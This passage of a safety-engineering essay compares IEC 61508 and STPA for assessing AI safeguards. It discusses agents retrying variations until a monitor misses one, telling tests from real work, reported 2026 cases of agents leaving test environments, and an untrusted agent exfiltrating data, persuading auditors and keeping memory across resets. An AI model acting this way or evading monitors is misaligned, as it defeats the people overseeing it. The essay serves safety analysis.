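The advance commitment gives a company a new reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors estimate separate steps towards an attack. Both would help, but when an estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten, a company can still choose a plausible figure below the risk threshold. IEC 61508 guards against this more bluntly, by limiting the reliability a team may claim for an ordinary control system. A regulator could adopt a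 similar rule for AI safeguards, for example by capping the risk reduction a company may claim for refusal training unless it provides specified evidence.

Another objection is that a developer can't answer for everything people do with a general-purpose model. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law already has to distinguish causing something from being responsible for it, and regulators could likewise specify which harms count. They think risk thresholds make most sense where a single event could cause great harm and no other company is between the model's developer and the user.

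Somebody still has to choose the risk limit, and existing limits offer little guidance for the largest accidents. Across industries and countries, the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹, a factor of 100,000. The limit also depends on which hazards it covers. US regulators once set a separate limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ for each of debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch, and later replaced these with one limit of 10⁻⁴ for all three. An AI regulator would also have to choose between a limit for each kind of attack and one for all of them.

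The baseline is another difficulty. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that the model adds. But if each company measures that added risk against what its competitors' models are expected to make possible, each can excuse its own model by pointing to the others.

In May 2024, 16 companies promised in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define those thresholds by capabilities instead of risk estimates. Anthropic still used capability thresholds in its 2026 system cards and described the overall risk in words. This fits the recommendation to rely mainly on capabilities for now, but without a numerical risk threshold, outsiders can't check whether the capability thresholds are set at the right level.

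### Should AI have safety integrity levels?

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues for assigning SILs to AI. Analysts determine a control system's SIL by asking what happens if the system behaves wrongly, and the answer doesn't depend on what is inside it. An AI that performs a safety task can therefore need a SIL, and analysts can determine it by the usual methods. *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 workshop paper by Diemert, Millet and colleagues, covers the same subject.

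The argument is sound for deciding which level an AI needs, but showing that the AI achieves that level is harder because developers can no longer treat it as a black box. Testing alone supports only modest claims, so for conventional software IEC 61508 also relies on rigorous development. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, considers it an open question how to verify machine-learning components for safety-critical use.

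According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above because it may make software harder to understand, predict and test. That entry in the standard's list of development methods concerns AI used to correct faults, so applying it to every use of AI is a broad reading, but the reasons apply equally to a filter. Railway engineers have reached the same conclusion and do not currently use AI for tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track, where lives depend on high integrity, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

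A supporter of SILs for AI could reply that meeting a SIL has never proved much about conventional software either. Littlewood and Strigini find it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still don't agree on what following the practices for a given SIL shows about the result. If engineers accept a convention for ordinary programs, they could also list good practices for AI and attach levels to them.

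This reply overlooks a difference between the two kinds of software. Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful development is mainly evidence that a program has no faults, not that it fails at a particular rate. A trip that compares one pressure with one limit might have no faults, but Anthropic's classifiers do, since people have found requests that get past them. Careful development therefore can't show that the classifiers are fault-free, and Anthropic has to rely on measured failure rates, which attackers can make out of date.

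A SIL could still be useful for an AI filter that protects against ordinary mistakes by cooperative users. Its test cases can resemble real requests, and a claim of one failure in 100 requests would need only about 460 failure-free trials. For a filter meant to stop attackers, a company would do better to state the measured failure rates and how hard people tried to defeat the filter, because a label such as "SIL 1" would suggest a stable property that the filter does not have.

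### Equipment that does not resist

IEC 61508's calculations assume that the equipment does not act to defeat its protection. Gas in the reactor can corrode a valve or clog a sensor, but it doesn't change its behavior to get around a closed valve. The standard's requirement to consider malevolent action concerns people, not the equipment.

Engineers seldom state this assumption because almost everything they protect people from satisfies it. The assumption lets them estimate separately how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the protection fails in it. Suppose a monitor misses one harmful action in 1,000. If an AI agent attempts 100 such actions a year for reasons unrelated to the monitor, one will get through about every ten years. But if the agent tries a new variation each time the monitor blocks it, and the monitor has the same chance of missing each one, the agent has a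 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries, which might take only an afternoon.

The company can change that result by having the monitor stop the agent after the first block until a person has investigated. The agent then succeeds only if the monitor misses the first attempt, and the chance of that is one in 1,000 again. The reactor's owner would follow the same rule, leaving the feed valve shut until a technician had found out why the pressure rose.

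Stopping after the first block does not help if the agent can tell a test from real work, because the 4,600 failure-free trials would then show how it behaves when it recognises a test. It also does not help if the agent can alter the monitor or leave the computer the monitor runs on. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents got out of developers' test environments and acted on outside systems.

An agent can do this without any hostile aim. If a barrier keeps the agent from finishing its task, getting round the barrier can become another step in the task. The effect on the calculation is the same, because the protection becomes more likely to fail when people need it.

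*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses "safety" in the classical engineering sense of harm a system may do to its surroundings, and distinguishes it from security. Security engineers usually worry about outside attackers. When the equipment is an AI agent, the team also has to treat the equipment itself as a possible attacker, and average failure rates are a poor guide to what an attacker will do.

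A cautious team could claim no risk reduction for any safeguard that the agent can influence, such as a monitor that runs on a computer the agent administers. That would leave mainly physical limits, such as a missing network connection that the agent can't restore. These limits would make the agent less useful, because an agent with no connection to the outside can't do much of the work people want agents for.

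## Does a hazard analysis without the split do better?

Engineers can also search for hazards without first dividing a plant into equipment and protection. The best-known method of this kind is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at MIT. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) start from the idea that accidents can happen because parts interact badly, even if none has failed. They treat safety as keeping a system within limits. Anything that helps to do this is a controller, whether it is a trip, an ordinary process controller, an operator or a manager.

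### From losses to causes

In the first of STPA's four steps, analysts list the losses that the people concerned want to avoid. A loss can be an injury, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. This definition of loss is wider than IEC's definition of harm and clearly covers stolen savings and password data.

The analysts then name the system-level hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. This definition is narrower than that of "hazard" in IEC 61508. Gas at 10 bar is a hazard under the standard because it could hurt somebody, but it isn't a system-level hazard because the reactor's owner wants it there. Leveson and Thomas exclude an aircraft in flight for the same reason. At the reactor, the system-level hazards might include pressure above 20 bar and moving parts striking someone. The analysts invert each hazard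 to get a constraint, such as "the pressure must stay below 20 bar".

In the second step, the analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between the parts of the system, including people. The reactor's controller and trip would be side by side above the vessel, with the operators above both and the managers above the operators. The analysts don't assume that anyone obeys the commands. Each controller has a process model, which is the information about the plant that it bases its commands on. If the pressure sensor sticks at 10 bar, the trip's process model is wrong, and the valve will stay open however well the logic works.

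In the third step, the analysts ask how each command could lead to a system-level hazard. In the fourth, they work out why that might happen, and why the plant might fail to carry out a safe command.

### Four kinds of unsafe control action

Leveson and Thomas call a command a control action. It is unsafe if, in a particular context, it would lead to a system-level hazard. This can happen in four ways: the controller doesn't provide the action, provides it when it is harmful, provides it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or applies it too long. In their example, an aircraft's automatic brakes might not act after landing, might act during take-off, might act too late after touchdown, or might release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

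Here are the four kinds for the reactor's controller, its trip and a filter on a chatbot's answers:

| Kind | Controller: open the control valve | Trip: shut the feed valve | Filter: block an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The owner loses output, but nobody is in danger. | The pressure runs away and the valve stays open. | A recipe for a toxic gas reaches a poisoner. |
| Provided when harmful | The valve opens when the pressure is already too high. | The valve closes on a technician's hand. | A nurse treating a poisoned child gets no answer. |
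| Wrongly timed or ordered | Gas enters before the reaction has started. | The valve closes too late to keep the pressure below 20 bar. | The filter acts after the user has read the first hundred words. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The valve stays open after the pressure has reached 10 bar. | The valve reopens before anyone has found out why the pressure rose. | The filter stops one answer, then lets the user go on trying new wordings. |

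A list of dangerous failures would include the missed runaway and the missed recipe but leave out the crushed hand and the unanswered nurse. It would include the late actions only if something had broken, because a valve that closes as fast as its designers specified has not failed. It might also leave out the valve that reopens early, since the trip had already prevented the burst as intended.

The search for causes also turns up cases where the equipment does what people have set it to do. The trip might act too late because managers raised its setting to 18 bar after losing several batches. The filter might miss the recipe because the company loosened it when chemists complained, or changed the underlying model without retesting the filter.

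Leveson and Thomas describe a real accident of this type. An aircraft's thrust reversers help it slow down on the runway but are dangerous in the air, so its software prevented the pilots from using them until sensors showed the wheels were down and turning. On a very wet runway, the wheels slid over the water, the software kept the reversers locked, and the aircraft ran off the end into a small hill. The lock is a protective function, but its behaviour here would not be listed as a dangerous failure, because it had kept the reversers shut in the air.

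Leveson and Thomas say that the four categories are provably complete. This is plausible, but analysts still have to think of the contexts themselves. An analyst who had never considered that wheels can slide would not think of the wet runway by using the table.

Leveson and Thomas recommend starting STPA before anyone has chosen the safeguards, so the first control structure for the reactor might have no trip in it, just as the first analysis under IEC 61508 has none. The analysts would have to add the trip later and analyse its commands. STPA's advantage is that anyone who adds a controller to the diagram then has to ask all four questions about it, whereas IEC 61508 relies on the team to notice that its analysis needs repeating.

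STPA can miss hazards too. Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure doesn't usually capture physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire spreads. An analyst could draw the trip correctly and never notice that technicians have to reach past its valve. Language models pose a different problem, because Leveson and Thomas associate control with purposeful decisions and authority, and a chatbot has no authority over a poisoner who asks it a question. Analysts would have to stretch the definition of a command to include the chatbot's answer, or rely on catching the danger at the filter.

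### An untrusted agent inside an AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a scenario that already had a published safety analysis. Korbak and colleagues had sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for an AI agent doing research inside the company that built it. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, which might try to send secret code outside the company. The safeguards include a human auditor, software that clears the agent's memory between tasks, and two models that monitor the agent's work, one weaker but trusted and the other a second copy of the agent.

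Mylius treated the company as the system and the internet as its environment. He listed six losses and 18 system-level hazards, then followed one loss, that of intellectual property, and one hazard, the agent transmitting sensitive data. He drew the control structure, asked the four questions about each command, and developed four of the resulting unsafe control actions into scenarios.

In one, staff detect an attempt to take data but delay the shutdown because managers want urgent research finished and the security team can't overrule them. In another, a bug stops the memory reset from working, and nobody checks that the memory was erased. In a third, the agent persuades an auditor to pass harmful work, and in the fourth, it uses permitted file storage to keep information between resets. Only the faulty reset is a component failure in the ordinary sense.

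Mylius's table also includes unnecessary actions by the safeguards. Staff might shut the agent down when no data has left, or leave it off too long after an investigation. IEC 61508 would class a spurious shutdown caused by a fault as a safe failure, but Mylius's analysis lists lost research productivity among its six losses, so it treats an unnecessary shutdown as a harm to be weighed.

Two of his four examples don't quite fit the definition of an unsafe control action. A reset that doesn't work is a safe command that the system fails to carry out, and an auditor's wrong verdict is feedback. Under the handbook's method, both belong in the search for causes. The scenarios are still plausible, and Leveson and Thomas say confusing control with feedback usually has little effect on the results.

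It is harder to judge how much STPA added. Mylius says the analysis made several causes explicit, which would strengthen the safety case, but he also says Korbak and colleagues never meant their sketch to be exhaustive. He doesn't compare the analysis with the sketch item by item. Some of the gain may come from a second person spending more time on the problem.

Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes. STPA takes staff time, AI companies may lack people trained in it, and critics may object that a method without numbers is subjective. He replies that numerical methods can fail for unprecedented events, and recommends a small trial on a real system with information from its developers. He also notes that Khlaaf proposed STPA for behaviour that emerges when subsystems interact.

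### Applications in 2026

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to analyse a coding agent inside a generic AI company. Its control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. The engineer controls the agent, which controls the company's code. A team using the EUC model would have to decide whether the agent was equipment or control system, but in STPA it can be both a controller and a controlled process.

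The unsafe control action discussed in the analysis is a command to stop the agent that comes after the agent has already done harm. The command might be late because approval is slow or because the warning is waiting in a queue. A company that tested only whether the stop button worked would miss both causes. The underlying system-level hazard is that the safeguards no longer match the model's capabilities, which could happen as soon as the company installs a better model.

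They also used a related method to examine what AI developers publish about their safety arrangements. These documents name somebody who can expand a model's deployment, but nobody with the authority to reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the companies may have such a person without naming them publicly.

STPA can also lead to rules that software enforces. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe an agent that rearranges a user's calendar. When a medical appointment clashes with a meeting, the agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in an email to colleagues. The researchers derived two requirements from the interests of users and colleagues: emails must not contain private details without permission, and everyone invited must hear about a change. These requirements cover both harmful messages and missing ones.

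Doshi and colleagues turned these requirements into rules that a program separate from the agent would check before each action. In a simplified mathematical model, they searched every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and found leaks of private information only when the rules were absent. This result depends on someone labelling private information correctly. They limit their proposal to agents with a specific task, because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent.

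*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that itself performs hazard analysis. It treats the language model, the program that checks the tool's results, and the gate that releases its reports as controllers. One hazard it identifies is a report being emailed before the checker's errors are resolved. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) had already adapted the method to AI in general, with guidelines based on three case studies.

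### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. The older methods include fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers ask how each component could fail. Leveson and Thomas advocate STPA, and they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops for details.

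The first part of the claim has some support. Kim, in slides on subsea equipment, reports that when Japan's space agency tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft, STPA found everything in the fault tree, along with design flaws, software errors and hazardous interactions that the fault tree had left out. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, Thomas co-authored the report on that pilot.

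The claim about cost is weaker. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA, fault trees and FMEA with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. STPA was the most effective at identifying software safety requirements, but it took the most time. Experienced engineers might get different results, and the researchers wanted to repeat the experiment with industry experts.

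These studies compare STPA with particular techniques, not with IEC 61508, which lets teams choose how they look for hazards. STPA also differs less from the standard than advocates suggest. Mylius writes that traditional methods define a hazard as a potential source of harm "typically arising from component failure", but IEC's definition has no such condition, and the standard requires teams to examine normal operation. STPA's more distinctive contribution is a procedure for examining how protection can cause harm, as well as how it can fail to prevent it.

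### What the split provides

Under the EUC model, the reactor's trip may miss at most one runaway in 500. STPA does not give the owner a reliability target. Its constraint is that the pressure must stay below 20 bar, and a trip that misses one runaway in 100 and a trip that misses one in 10,000 both violate it. Leveson and Thomas deliberately leave likelihood out at this stage because they aim to identify behaviour to prevent, even if it leads to an accident only in the worst conditions.

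The owner needs likelihoods to choose between imperfect designs. STPA would show that adding a second trip creates another source of spurious closures, but not whether the extra injuries would outweigh the bursts the trip prevents. Analysts can rank unsafe control actions by the severity of the losses they lead to, which puts a death above a broken finger, but this doesn't help them compare a common minor injury with a rare fatal one.

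For AI, the lack of a probability is less of a disadvantage, because nobody can estimate one reliably. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random in the way that probability calculations require. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings because estimates from public documents would give a false impression of precision. But a company with a limited budget still has to decide which hazards to deal with first, even without a stated probability.

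Another argument for the split is that it makes responsibility clear, and here the two approaches are closer. In STPA, analysts assign responsibilities to every controller, including managers, which can reveal gaps such as the missing authority to reduce a model's deployment. IEC 61508 adds a limit on where the strictest engineering has to apply. Once the owner has designated the trip and shown that it is separate, engineers can retune the ordinary controller every week without reassessing the whole plant under the standard. Analysts who treat everything as a controller have to set that limit some other way.

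Independence is a stronger reason to keep the split. A control structure maps functions, so the controller and trip can appear as separate boxes even if they share a pressure sensor. Good analysts should find the shared sensor when they look for causes, but IEC 61508 requires the team to demonstrate separation before treating a control system that places demands on the trip as ordinary equipment.

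The results of STPA also depend on who does it. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts using the same documents to draw different control structures and find different hazards. They had a language model suggest candidate causes, which may have influenced what they considered. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal search for causes, partly because beginners can get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. The first steps of IEC 61508 also depend on the analyst, as the choice of boundary for Fowler's busy road showed, but its later calculations make disagreements easier to locate, since two teams that assume different runaway rates can see why their targets differ.

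### Using STPA and IEC 61508 together

A team can use STPA to find the hazards and IEC 61508 to decide how much protection they require. Suppose the reactor's team finds through STPA that the trip's valve can injure a technician, a hazard that the SIL calculation alone would have left out. The team could divide the tolerable 2 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, allowing 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for bursts and 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the valve. With 0.1 runaways a year, the trip may miss at most 1.5 in 1,000 of them, which is an ordinary SIL 2 target. If one spurious closure in 500 injures somebody, the trip may close the valve spuriously no more than 0.025 times a year, or once in 40 years.

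Nuclear engineers have done something similar. In slides for the US Electric Power Research Institute, Gibson (2022) cites IEC 61508's requirement for a hazard analysis and uses STPA to meet it. HAZCADS, the institute's procedure for digital control systems, combines STPA with fault trees, which help engineers judge consequences and set priorities.

Car makers have a similar reason to combine methods, because ISO 26262 requires a risk assessment as well as a hazard analysis. *Using STPA in an ISO 26262 Compliant Process*, by Mallya, Pantelic and colleagues, examines how STPA can fit into that process.

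IEC is preparing a new standard for defence equipment, IEC 63187. *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes* (2024), a list from MIT, includes it among the standards that use STPA. According to *IEC 63187*, an article about the draft, existing safety standards tend to focus on failures of individual parts, and the new one will supplement IEC 61508 with methods from systems engineering. Part 1 is due to be published in April 2027 (IEC, 2025). Carlucci and colleagues report doubts about whether even this standard would fully cover advanced general-purpose AI.

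In the AI applications of 2025 and 2026, none of Mylius, Carlucci and colleagues, or Doshi and colleagues sets a failure target. Doshi and colleagues would need one least, because they want rules that always block a forbidden action. The program enforcing those rules could still contain a fault, but a company could develop and test it much as it would a reactor trip. A fixed rule that private data must never enter an outgoing email is easier to verify than a filter trained on examples to recognize dangerous answers.
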